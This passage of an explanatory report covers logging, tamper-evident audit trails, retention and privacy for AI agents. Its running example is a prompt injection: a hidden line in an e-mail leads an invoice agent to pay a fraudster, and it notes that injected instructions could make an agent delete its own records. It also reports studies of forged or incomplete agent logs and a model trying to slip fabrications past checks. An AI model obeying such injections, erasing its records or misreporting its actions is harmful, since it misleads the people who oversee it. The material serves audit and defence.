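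Mismatched clocks cause similar confusion when records come from several machines. Dapper corrects for this by relying on the fact that one computer must send a message before another can receive it. Suppose the scaffolding sends its ledger query at 09:14:20.0 and gets the answer at 09:14:20.6, but the ledger's own clock shows that the ledger worked on the query from 09:14:17.3 to 09:14:17.5. The ledger's clock must then be between 2.7 and 3.1 seconds slow. If the ledger's log shows that someone edited the supplier's entry at 09:14:19, the edit appears to have come before the query. It actually came at least a second after the answer, so it cannot have influenced the payment. With synchronised clocks, the investigator would not have to work this out.

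### Passwords in the log

Software also records data that nobody meant to keep. Websites normally store passwords only in scrambled form. In May 2018 Twitter asked its users to consider changing their passwords because a bug had written them to an internal log before the scrambling was complete. In March 2019 Facebook disclosed that it had stored hundreds of millions of passwords in readable form on its internal systems. Ireland's data protection authority fined Facebook's parent company, Meta, €91 million over this in 2024.

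In those cases, a program wrote a known secret to the wrong place, and engineers could correct the program. Secrets in AI logs are harder to control because users can paste a password into any message, and an agent can find one in any file it opens. Filters can recognise access keys with a fixed format, but they cannot detect every password in an ordinary sentence. A log that contains full prompts therefore needs at least as much protection as the most sensitive system the agent can read.

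### Unread alerts and missing entries

On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes after a faulty software update. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that, before trading opened that morning, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error connected to the fault. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. An AI provider could likewise keep a complete log of injection warnings that nobody reads. Each type of warning needs a named recipient, and the log should show whether that person opened each warning.

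Logging can also stop without anyone noticing. In 2024 Microsoft told customers that a bug in its internal monitoring software had lost part of their security logs from more than two weeks in September. An empty log from such a period looks much like a log from a quiet one. Sigelman and colleagues had a related problem with Dapper, Google's tracing system. They could only estimate how many programs supported tracing, because Dapper could not detect programs that produced no traces. Their team occasionally checked for services whose owners had turned tracing off, usually because they were worried about speed. All of these changes were reversed after measurements showed that the overhead was immaterial.

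Comparing the log with an independent record can reveal such gaps. If the bank lists 1,204 payments by the invoice agent in March and the wholesaler's log contains 1,198, six runs are missing. A deployer also has to decide what happens if the log is unavailable. Google could let people turn Dapper off as a safety measure because searches still work well without tracing. An agent that makes payments should probably wait until it can record them.

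### Recording every order on the stock market

The US securities markets are a large-scale test of recording without sampling. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, and regulators took almost five months to publish their main report on it. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of every trade in listed shares and options and every order placed, changed or cancelled. Brokers began reporting to it only in 2020. They must keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time, and exchanges must generally keep theirs within 100 microseconds.

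By the middle of the decade, running the database cost roughly $250 million a year, several times what the SEC had expected when it approved the plan in 2016. That is about $1 million per trading day. If the database takes in 400 billion events a day, which is a realistic order of magnitude, processing a million events costs about $2.50. These figures exclude what brokers spend on preparing their reports.

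Supporters argue that regulators can now follow an order from one exchange to another without first collecting records in different formats from dozens of firms. SEC commissioner Hester Peirce objects to the government monitoring the trades of millions of people it doesn't suspect of anything. Other opponents fear what a hacker could do with the database. The trading firm Citadel Securities and a trade association challenged the cost-sharing formula in court because it allowed the exchanges to pass their share on to brokers. In July 2025 a federal appeals court set the formula aside, partly because the SEC had relied on its outdated economic analysis from 2016.

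The SEC partly accepted the privacy objection in February 2025, when it exempted firms from reporting the names, addresses and birth years of most individual investors. The database still receives these investors' orders under a code, and investigators can ask the broker whose code it is. This seems a good compromise, since the record of events stays complete and only people with a reason to ask learn the names.

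### When the text is the evidence

AI providers cannot copy this compromise directly. A stock order has a few fields, such as price, quantity and time, and still makes sense when a code replaces the customer's name. But a conversation in which someone describes an illness, a divorce or a dispute with an employer may identify that person even without a name. Removing every revealing detail could also remove the sentence that led to the model's error.

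Dapper's designers avoided the problem by recording the names of the operations that programs called but not the data passed between them. They considered privacy non-negotiable, and omitting the data made it only slightly harder to find a slow server. Records without content can also be used to answer some questions about accountability. Google used Dapper to check whether programs used the required authentication and encryption, and whether those with sensitive data contacted systems they were not supposed to. A text-free trace of the invoice run could show that the agent paid without a separate approval step, if approvals normally have their own span.

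A trace without the text could not show why the agent paid a fraudster, because the cause was a sentence in an e-mail. The text that explains a failure may also be more private than anything the user saw. Pirch and colleagues point out that an agent's intermediate messages can contain sensitive data never meant for the user. The ledger query, for example, might return the supplier's whole entry when the agent needs only the account number. The separate storage that OpenTelemetry recommends therefore matters more for AI systems than it did for web searches. It lets many engineers work with the spans of every run, while only a few people, each with a recorded reason, open the text.

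## Making changes to logs detectable

People who can read the text of a log can often change it too. If the wholesaler sues over its €18,400, the record of the invoice run becomes evidence, and several parties could have a reason to alter it. A fraudster with access to the wholesaler's systems would want to delete the e-mail. The employee who let the agent pay without approval might want to add one. The provider might want to remove the two account numbers from the reasoning trace. The agent can also edit files, so a hidden instruction could make it delete its own records after the payment.

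An intruder usually gains access after logging has started and is limited to what is on the machine. An employee with administrator rights can change stored files at any time. The company that keeps the log, whether provider or deployer, controls the machines, software and keys, so no protection that depends only on those can prevent it from altering the log.

In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) consider it impractical to stop a dishonest company from changing or destroying records it holds. They aim to make logs tamper-evident, so that changes can be detected, rather than tamper-proof.

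### Separated permissions and write-once storage

The simplest way to protect the log from the agent is to have a separate program write it under its own account, preferably on another machine, and to give the agent's account no right to edit or delete the files. Common agents do not separate permissions well. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, the code that controls access to files runs with the same privileges as the code that processes input, so an attacker who takes over the input-processing code may get past the access controls.

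Write-once storage accepts new records but does not let anyone overwrite old ones. Schneier and Kelsey point out in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion, and that preventing it takes hardware such as a writable CD or a paper printout. They mention Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer so that an intruder could not erase the log. Cloud companies sell a modern version, in which the storage service blocks anyone from changing or deleting a file before a set date. Software usually enforces this block on ordinary disks, so a person with full control of the service may be able to get around it. Write-once storage also preserves mistakes, so a password logged by accident cannot be removed until the set date has passed.

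### A hash chain on three records

The fingerprints of prompts and session logs described earlier are usually hashes, short numbers that a hash function computes from a text of any length. The same text always gives the same hash, and with a good function, nobody can find another text with the same hash. In a hash chain, the software computes each record's hash from the record and the previous hash.

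As a toy example, suppose we compute each new hash by multiplying the previous hash by 7, adding the number in the new record, and keeping the last three digits. The first record of the invoice run contains the account number in the ledger, the second the account number the agent paid, and the third the invoice number. Somebody then changes the second record so that the agent seems to have paid the genuine account.

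| Record | Original | Hash | After the change | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Account in ledger | 7 × 0 + 4408 = 4,408 | 408 | 7 × 0 + 4408 = 4,408 | 408 |
| 2. Account paid | 7 × 408 + 7731 = 10,587 | 587 | 7 × 408 + 4408 = 7,264 | 264 |
| 3. Invoice paid | 7 × 587 + 2291 = 6,400 | 400 | 7 × 264 + 2291 = 4,139 | 139 |

If the forger changes only the record, its stored hash of 587 no longer matches. If the forger corrects that hash to 264, the third hash no longer matches. If the forger recomputes every hash to the end, the chain has no internal errors, but its last hash is now 139. Anyone who wrote down the original last hash, 400, can tell that something has changed.

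Real systems use much stronger hash functions. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a paper on controlling what AI agents may do, uses SHA-256, which produces 32-byte hashes, and includes a sequence number in each entry. Its checking program recomputes the chain from the beginning and reports the first break.

A forger can also cut records off the end. For example, the first two records above form a valid chain that ends in 587. *BioFirewall* (2026), on biosecurity screening for AI agents, therefore lets the checker supply the latest hash and the number of entries from a separate source. According to the paper, without such a source its chain detects accidents and tampering by people without special rights, but not a rewrite by whoever administers the log.

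### Keys that the machine destroys

Schneier and Kelsey's scheme dates from 1998 and protects old records from a later intruder, even one who takes over the whole machine. The logging machine starts with a secret key and gives a copy to a trusted machine elsewhere. For each record, it then does the following:

1. It derives an encryption key from the current secret key and the type of record, and encrypts the record.
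2. It adds the encrypted record to the hash chain.
3. It computes a check code from the newest chain hash and the secret key.
4. It hashes the secret key to get the next one and destroys the old one.

An intruder who breaks in after record 500 finds key 501. Because nobody can run a hash function backwards, the intruder cannot work out keys 1 to 500, and without them cannot read the earlier records or forge their check codes. The cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee called this protection forward integrity. The trusted machine can recompute every key from the first one and test the whole log.

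The scheme does not protect records written after the break-in, because the intruder then controls what the machine writes. If the intruder deletes earlier records, the trusted machine will detect the deletion, but only when it next receives the log. How often the two machines should communicate depends on how often the company expects a break-in.

Because the method encrypts each record with its own key, the wholesaler could also give an auditor the keys to the tool calls but not to the clerk's messages. The auditor could still check the entire chain, because it is built from the encrypted records.

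However, anyone who holds the first key can forge every record, including the trusted machine and a dishonest provider that keeps a copy. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) uses public-key cryptography so that people can verify records without being able to create them. This removes the need to trust the checker, but the provider could still rewrite its own log.

### Hash trees

Checking one record in a chain can mean going through all the others. For a billion records, the hashes alone take up 32 gigabytes. Checking a record in a hash tree takes much less work. To build the tree, the software hashes each record, pairs the hashes, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash remains. This last hash, called the root, changes if any record changes.

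*RFC 9162*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, gives the example of a log with seven records. To prove that record 4 is in the log, its operator supplies an inclusion proof made up of three hashes: that of record 3, the combined hash of records 1 and 2, and the combined hash of records 5 to 7. The checker hashes record 4, combines the result with these three in order, and compares the outcome with the root. Each further hash doubles the number of records the log can hold, so a proof for a billion records needs about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. Crosby and Wallach's prototype needed 3 kilobytes for a proof in a log of 80 million events, and they estimated that a chain would need 800 megabytes.

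A consistency proof shows that a newer log contains all of an older one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose an auditor has the root from when the log had three records and now receives a root for seven. The operator supplies four hashes: those of records 3 and 4, the combined hash of 1 and 2, and the combined hash of 5 to 7. The auditor recomputes the old root from the hash of record 3 and the combined hash of 1 and 2, and the new root from all four hashes. If both match, nobody has changed the first three records. A consistency proof for a billion records needs at most 31 hashes.

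None of these hashes reveals the text of other customers' records, so the wholesaler could check its own invoice run without seeing anyone else's. The method also needs little computing power. In 2009 the prototype handled and signed 1,750 events a second on a single processor core, or about 151 million a day.

### Lodging the root with an outsider

A provider that keeps the whole tree can change a record and quickly compute a new root. It can also give different people roots from different trees. For instance, the wholesaler's tree could include the hidden line while the regulator's leaves it out. Each tree would pass every test when checked alone. The provider must therefore give each new root to parties it does not control, and those parties must compare the roots they receive.

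Certificate Transparency, specified in *RFC 9162*, shows how this can work on a large scale. Websites prove their identity with certificates, and public logs list these certificates so that a site's owner can notice one that nobody ordered. When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp. The holder can later demand an inclusion proof, which shows that the certificate is in the log, and a log that cannot produce one has evidently misbehaved. *RFC 9162* warns that a log could still show different clients inconsistent views of its contents, and it leaves the remedy to other specifications.

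AI providers could return a similar receipt with every answer. Only the roots would be public, because conversations are private, but the wholesaler could keep its receipts and demand a proof for any of them. Crosby and Wallach stress that a log is tamper-evident only if someone examines it. If a provider removes 60 records and its customers check 5% of their receipts at random, the chance that at least one check fails is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or 95%. For a single removed record the chance is only 5%, although a customer in a dispute would check the receipt for that record.

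The outsider can be a commercial timestamping service, a public log or an auditor. *NovaFabric* uses a standard timestamping protocol and keeps a separate hash tree for each customer. Some newer papers prefer a blockchain, but *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which uses one, says the alternatives can provide similar properties if their users state whom they trust. The outsider's independence matters because, according to the same paper, a log inside the operator's own domain still requires trust in the operator. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that machines record each other's latest hash in their own logs. The wholesaler and the provider could exchange hashes this way with every request.

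The provider can change a log entry undetected until it lodges the next root. If it lodges a root every hour on the hour, it can rewrite the log of the 09:14 invoice run until 10:00. Hourly roots would be ample here because the fraud comes to light weeks later. A year of hourly roots takes up 280 kilobytes.

The table shows which changes to existing records each method makes detectable, or in the first two rows prevents.

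| Protection | Later intruder | The agent | Employee with administrator rights | Company that keeps the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate account for the log | Sometimes | Yes | No | No |
| Write-once storage | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Only if someone else runs it |
| Hash chain alone | Clumsy edits | Clumsy edits | Clumsy edits | No |
| Keys replaced and destroyed | Yes, for earlier records | Yes, for earlier records | Yes, without a copy of the first key | No |
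| Root held by an outsider | Yes, once lodged | Yes, once lodged | Yes, once lodged | Yes, once lodged |

### Events that never reach the log

All these methods protect a record only once the software has written it, so they would have sealed the faked tool calls in the Hugging Face transcripts just like genuine ones. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which combines a chain, a tree and a blockchain for AI agents, is explicitly not designed to ensure that logs are complete.

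Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that no seal on a log can show that every event was recorded. Suppose the invoice agent makes three payments in March, all with approval. If it also made a fourth without approval and its software never recorded it, the log would be the same, including every hash and signature. An auditor could not determine from the log whether the fourth payment happened. One unapproved payment in the records is enough to refute the claim that a person approves every payment, but supporting the claim requires evidence from outside the log that no payment is missing.

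*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on aider, a coding agent, by adding a hash chain to its scaffolding and making the scaffolding write false records. In 14 runs the scaffolding left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28.

Records can also be incomplete without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used research agent, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several at once, the scaffolding rejects the reply and prompts the model again, without recording the reply or the rejection. The records of 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs with GPT-5.5 were missing tool calls, and nothing in them indicated a gap.

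Careful reading does not reliably reveal changes to a record. When Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records, a panel of human readers flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the unaltered ones. Of three AI models, the one best at telling the two apart flagged 49% and 5%.

### A second record

Sequence numbers reveal some omissions. If entry 212 follows entry 210, someone has removed or lost entry 211. But an event that never reaches the log gets no number, so it is better if someone other than the log's owner assigns the numbers. If the wholesaler numbers its requests from 1 to 500 and the provider's log contains 499 of them, both can see which one is missing.

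A more thorough remedy is a second record that the agent's software cannot write to. Dai and colleagues recorded the agent's traffic with the model and its actions on the computer, two points no agent can avoid. They then compared this record with the agent's own log. Anything found only in the second record had been omitted from the log, and anything found only in the log had been invented or changed.

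With all rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations in runs with GPT-5.5 and wrongly flagged none of the 84 clean records. An earlier round found 109 of 115 alterations, but with only the exceptions named beforehand it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records, mostly because of one harmless feature of how runs end. An AI model that knew the rules tried to get fabrications past them and found one gap, which a one-line change closed. The second record was a modest 1.08 times as large as the logs it checked, though the way the researchers stored it raised that to 2.78. The tests covered short programming tasks of at most seven minutes.

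Both points of capture are necessary. In one experiment, the scaffolding changed the output of a failed software test to a pass before it reached the model or the log of the model's traffic, so that log contained the false result. The operating system had recorded that the test program ended with an error, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

Whoever runs the second record could falsify it too. Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's copies of 708 calls and found that each exactly matched their own. A deployer and a provider can check each other this way if both keep the text, so the check isn't possible under zero data retention.

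The records of tool operators and customers serve the same purpose, as in the earlier comparison of the bank's payments with the wholesaler's log. Zhao describes an invented firm that claims a person approves every external e-mail its agent sends. A mail gateway records each delivery, and a separate server records each permission, including the recipient and the hash of the attachment. One e-mail went out after a click in the agent's own chat window, but the server's log, which is complete for the period, contains no permission for it, so the claim is false. In another case, the gateway shows four e-mails and the agent's signed log only three. The auditor cannot tell whether the agent sent the fourth, because a person could have used the same account. If the server's log for the relevant hour is lost, the right verdict is "undecidable", since a missing record of permission does not prove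 that nobody gave it.

Reasoning traces are harder to match because no outsider sees them. However, the provider usually reports how many reasoning tokens it charged for, so an auditor could check the stored trace against that number. A trace that is much shorter has a gap. If the deployer has kept its encrypted copy of the reasoning, the auditor could also supervise the decryption and compare the result with the provider's log.

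### Deleting a record while the chain stays valid

A log that nobody can change conflicts with people's right to have their data erased. If the software hashes the plain text into the chain, nobody can recompute that link once the text is deleted.

The usual answer is to encrypt each record under its own key, build the chain over the encrypted records, and destroy a record's key when the record has to be deleted. The encrypted record stays in place but can no longer be read, and the chain still verifies. The provider doesn't have to change backups of the log, but it does have to destroy every backup of the key. A billion 32-byte keys take up 32 gigabytes, which would cost 64 cents a month to store at the rate assumed earlier. Each record needs its own key because, under the simpler scheme of one key per day, deleting one customer's conversation would delete everyone's from that day.

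The chain in *aiAuthZ* covers the system's decisions and hashes of the content, so the software can delete the encrypted text completely. Each deletion becomes a new entry in the chain, which matters because an operator could use privacy as an excuse to destroy evidence. Crosby and Wallach's trees go further and let the operator prove that it deleted only records that met an agreed rule, such as being more than a year old.

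The remaining hash may still be personal data, depending on how the software made it and who holds it. Europe's data protection authorities said in 2014 that hashing generally disguises an identity without making the data anonymous. A short text is easy to recover from a plain hash by hashing guesses until one matches. A ten-digit phone number has ten billion possible values, and a modern graphics card can hash them all within seconds. Guessing becomes infeasible if the provider adds a long random number to the text before hashing and destroys that number along with the key.

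In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that the same pseudonymised data can be personal for one holder and not for another, depending on whether the holder has reasonable means of identifying the person. A timestamping service that holds only the root hash of a million records has no such means. The provider has a weaker case if its log entry still contains a user's identifier, a time and a decision, because those fields can be personal data even if the text is deleted. If the provider also removes the identifier and has destroyed the key and the random number, it has a good argument that the remaining hash is no longer personal data.

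### Current practice and NIST's questions

Few agents have any of these protections. Dai and colleagues examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks in 2026 and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen had none of these protections. The other three had a log that only accepts additions, and one of them also computed a checksum over the log. An AI model made these assessments. A second model from another company gave the same assessment for 15 of the 16 frameworks and partial credit for the other.

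*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry survey in which 28% of organisations said they could trace their agents' actions to a responsible person in all their systems. At the other 72%, even a log in which any change would be detectable might not show on whose behalf an agent had acted.

Standards are at an early stage. A draft from the IETF requires audit records to be tamper-evident, but Zhao notes that its minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient. A log of the invoice run could meet that minimum and still omit the fraudster's account.

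In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a draft concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues' *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. NIST took comments on it until 2 April (NIST, 2026). The paper consists mostly of questions and imposes no duties. One question, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, is how organisations can make agents log their actions and intent in "tamper-proof, verifiable ways". According to Surapani and colleagues, the paper also identifies the integrity of audit trails as a gap and calls for logs that resist tampering by the agents themselves.

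A separate account and an outside root would do much to achieve that for actions, but intent is harder to establish. Surapani and colleagues point out that a signature can prove which key approved a task, but not that the key's owner intended every step that followed. If a clerk signs off on "pay this week's invoices", the signature is no evidence that the clerk wanted €18,400 to go to an account ending in 7731.

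## How long to keep logs, and what that does to privacy

A tamper-evident log is no use to the wholesaler if the provider has already deleted it. The invoice agent paid the fraudster on 3 March 2026. If the real supplier sends its reminder 45 days later, on 17 April, a provider with a 30-day limit will have deleted the reasoning trace by 2 April. A longer limit would preserve the trace, but it would also keep the messages of every customer who has nothing to investigate.

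### What the providers keep

Anthropic explains its retention periods on two help pages, *How long do you store my data?* for consumers and *How long do you store my organization’s data?* for businesses. OpenAI covers consumers in *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and businesses in its developer documentation. Google's rules are spread over more pages, including *Gemini* for its consumer app, *Abuse monitoring* for developers who use the Gemini API directly, and its terms for cloud customers.

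| Record | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | 18 months by default |
| Business request through the API | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days; some features until the customer deletes the data | Gemini API: 55 days; Google Cloud: normally only flagged prompts |
| Flagged conversation | Up to 2 years; safety scores up to 7 years | Over 30 days if the law or protection from harm requires it | Google Cloud: up to 90 days |
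| Strongest models | 30 days, or a log in the customer's own storage | Same periods, but OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a customer | Up to 30 days for one variant of Gemini 4 Argon |

A user's choices can change these periods considerably. If a Claude user allows training on their chats, Anthropic may keep them in de-identified form for up to five years. If a user gives a thumbs-down, Anthropic also keeps the data that comes with it for five years. OpenAI may keep a "temporary" chat for up to 30 days, according to *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. Google keeps a copy of Gemini chats for 72 hours even when the user has turned off saving.

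Google also keeps chats for up to three years if human reviewers have read them, as Google (2025) explained and Terms.Law, a legal website, still reports. Google stores these chats separately from the user's account, so the user cannot have them erased, even by deleting the chat history, and an investigator cannot find them by the user's name.

Deployers often have a much longer record than the provider. Claude Enterprise keeps conversations indefinitely unless the customer sets a limit, and Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists a default retention period of six years for transcripts of sessions on employees' own computers. OpenAI's compliance logs for business customers last 30 days, and OpenAI advises customers who need them for longer to download them continuously.

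None of the three companies' published terms set a separate retention period for raw reasoning. The terms refer to prompts and outputs, and a customer can only guess whether a trace that nobody outside the provider can read counts as an output. Anthropic's pages are also hard to reconcile. On its help page for businesses, Anthropic promises to delete API prompts and outputs within 30 days, but in its developer documentation it states that it retains no conversation content by default except for its strongest models. A wholesaler that needs to know whether a log exists should ask the provider before an incident and get the answer in writing.

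### Zero data retention and its exceptions

Providers offer zero data retention to selected business customers. Anthropic's sales team enables it for each organisation separately, and it does not cover the consumer plans or the ordinary chat interface for companies. OpenAI approves customers individually and makes them responsible for their users' compliance with its rules. Google exempts cloud customers with a negotiated master agreement from its standard abuse logging. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* lists several features that these customers must still avoid or turn off to get zero retention. One interface stores conversations unless the request disables storage. Google also keeps queries from searches through Google Search in its logs for up to three days, and prompts and answers from searches through Google Maps for 30 days. Customers cannot turn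 off either kind of storage.

Zero-retention agreements have other exceptions too. Anthropic may keep a flagged session for up to two years, and it retains the results of its safety classifiers. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report them. OpenAI may also store cached keys and values in encrypted form for up to 24 hours on the machines that ran the model, and Google does something similar by default on models that support it.

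A customer can also use features that the arrangement doesn't cover without noticing. Anthropic's agreement excludes batch jobs, which Anthropic stores for 29 days, and code execution, where data can remain for up to 30 days. Anthropic generally does not block requests that use these features. If the invoice agent ran a program on Anthropic's servers to add up the items on an invoice, the wholesaler's agreement would not cover the data in that program, and the wholesaler would get no warning.

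### Different terms for the strongest models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including for customers with zero retention agreements. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will get through. If each version has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). A filter that keeps no record of earlier requests cannot detect the series.

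Anthropic expected its data retention rule to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to a risk report quoted in Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models and that Microsoft restricted their internal use.

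In August, OpenAI announced a different approach, called Private Safety Processing, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Automated systems compare related conversations in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a suspected problem, while the customer receives the full alert. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* described a similar system. Anthropic's software checks a rolling window of the customer's traffic for serious misuse and stolen passwords, and sends warnings to the customer without anyone at Anthropic needing to read the text. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer then needs its own staff to deal with the alerts.

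In December, customers with Anthropic's older zero retention agreements still needed special permission to use its strongest models, but eligible customers could use them with the new system. Google Cloud logs all prompts and responses for Claude Fable and Mythos and OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna models, and keeps them for up to 30 days, although customers can apply for zero retention on the OpenAI models. Google applies special terms to only one of its own models, a variant of Gemini 4 Argon with looser limits on cybersecurity work.

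Both new systems rely on a log and change only who holds it. This suits the wholesaler, which wants to find out how a fraudster tricked its agent and can keep the log as long as it likes. It works less well for an outside investigator when the customer caused the harm, because the customer then holds the main evidence and has the strongest reason to delete it.

### What a stored conversation exposes

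A reasoning trace can contain information about users that they never stated. Suppose someone asks for a diet that is safe with lithium tablets. The answer might discuss only salt and fluids, while the trace includes an inference that the user probably has bipolar disorder. The provider then holds a diagnosis that may be wrong, though models are good at such guesses. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich showed that GPT-4 could infer details such as location, income and sex from people's Reddit posts with up to 85% accuracy.

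The log also contains information about people who have never used the system. The supplier's bookkeeper, whose e-mails the invoice agent reads every month, may not know that an AI company has copies of them.

Several leaks show what can go wrong:

- In March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats. It may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period.
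- In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million log lines that included chat histories and secret keys.
- In August 2025 Forbes reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, because the "share" button published them on the open web.

Hidden reasoning can also expose private data. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that outsiders could recover this reasoning from sealed blocks, and that 315,320 published blocks contained 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials.

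A shorter retention period limits how much a leak can expose, though it would not have prevented the first two leaks. If a provider handles a million conversations a day, a thief who copies every stored log gets 30 million conversations under a 30-day limit and 365 million under a one-year limit.

People may also stop asking certain questions if they expect someone to keep a record. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance. The effect may differ in size for chatbots, since the study concerned government surveillance and an encyclopedia. But people reveal far more personal things to chatbots than they do when looking up an article, and someone who is afraid to describe a symptom gets worse advice.

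### The New York Times and OpenAI

A court can override a provider's retention period. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar claims. The plaintiffs wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and argued that people who had used it to get around a paywall might delete those chats. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete.

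OpenAI had promised to erase deleted chats within 30 days unless it had legal or security reasons to keep them. The order gave it a legal reason to keep the deleted chats of hundreds of millions of people who had nothing to do with the case. It covered the consumer plans, ChatGPT Team and ordinary API customers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero data retention. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's objection in June.

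The general duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement between the parties that Wang approved in October. The logs OpenAI had already preserved remained available for the case, and it still had to preserve chats from accounts the publishers had identified.

By then the dispute was about which conversations the publishers could read. They had asked for 120 million, and OpenAI had offered a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations. On 7 November 2025, Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of the conversations were irrelevant to the case, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant ones. In December Wang refused to reconsider, and Stein upheld her decision on 5 January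 2026.

The judges had reasonable grounds, because a company that selects the evidence against itself could leave out the worst of it, and measuring how often ChatGPT copied articles also requires counting the chats in which it didn't. The court also limited who could see the sample. Stein noted that users had given their messages to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose calls the authorities secretly record. Even so, someone who deleted a chat in June 2025 had good reason to think it would be gone by August. Among API users, only customers with zero data retention had privacy that did not depend on a judge's view of what was proportionate.

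### Limits in European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets no fixed limit on how long companies can keep personal data. It requires them to use only the data they need for a stated purpose (data minimisation) and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than that purpose requires (storage limitation). Tracing wrong payments, which customers usually report within a year, is a better purpose than a possible future investigation, which would justify keeping everything forever. A company that logs runs to trace wrong payments can work out which runs' logs it needs and when to delete them.

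People can also demand that a company erase their data, and the company normally has a month to respond. It may refuse if it needs the data to meet a legal duty or deal with a legal claim. So a provider could keep the invoice trace once the wholesaler had threatened to sue, but a general worry about future lawsuits would hardly justify keeping every trace.

People can also use the GDPR to have a record kept. If a company no longer needs someone's data but the person needs it for a legal claim, the person can require the company to store it and not use it for anything else. A patient who received dangerous advice from a chatbot could use this right if the request arrives before the data is due to be deleted.

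A blanket duty to keep every conversation would face a serious objection in Europe. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telephone and internet companies keep records of all their customers' communications for six months to two years. The court objected that the directive covered people with no connection to serious crime and did not set periods according to how useful the data was. That directive served the police and excluded the content of messages. AI logs serve other purposes, but they do include the content, so a rule for them would need narrower limits. (The six-month minimum in the EU's AI Act applies only to certain high-risk systems.)

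### Redaction, pseudonyms, aggregates and split keys

Several techniques reduce the privacy cost of a log, and each makes some investigations harder.

| Technique | What the wholesaler could still learn | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | The agent obeyed a hidden line | Whether the two account numbers differed |
| Consistent pseudonyms | The ledger had account A and the agent paid account B | The link to the bank's records, unless someone keeps the key |
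| Aggregate analysis | How often agents pay changed accounts | Everything about its own payment |
| Encryption with split keys | Everything, once enough key holders agree | Time, and routine checks of the text |

Redaction deletes names, numbers and other identifying details, but it always misses some. Suppose one in ten of 20 million conversations contains a single identifying detail, and redaction software finds 99% of them. It would still leave identifying details in 20,000 conversations.

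Pseudonyms preserve more, as long as the software always replaces an account number with the same code. But they failed to protect users' identities in 2006, when AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users with a number in place of each name. Reporters from The New York Times soon identified user 4417749 from her searches as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia. Sidhu and colleagues cite such attacks as a reason not to rely on pseudonyms or aggregation alone.

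Aggregate analysis reports on groups of conversations. Anthropic presented an early system of this type, Clio, in December 2024. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio drops groups with too few users, and a further check removes descriptions that might still identify someone. Analysts can see a topic such as "paying supplier invoices" and its size without opening any conversation. A provider could use this to notice that agents at 300 companies had started paying new accounts in the same week. It can also delete the conversations and keep the results to study trends. But the results would not show that one invoice among thousands was forged.

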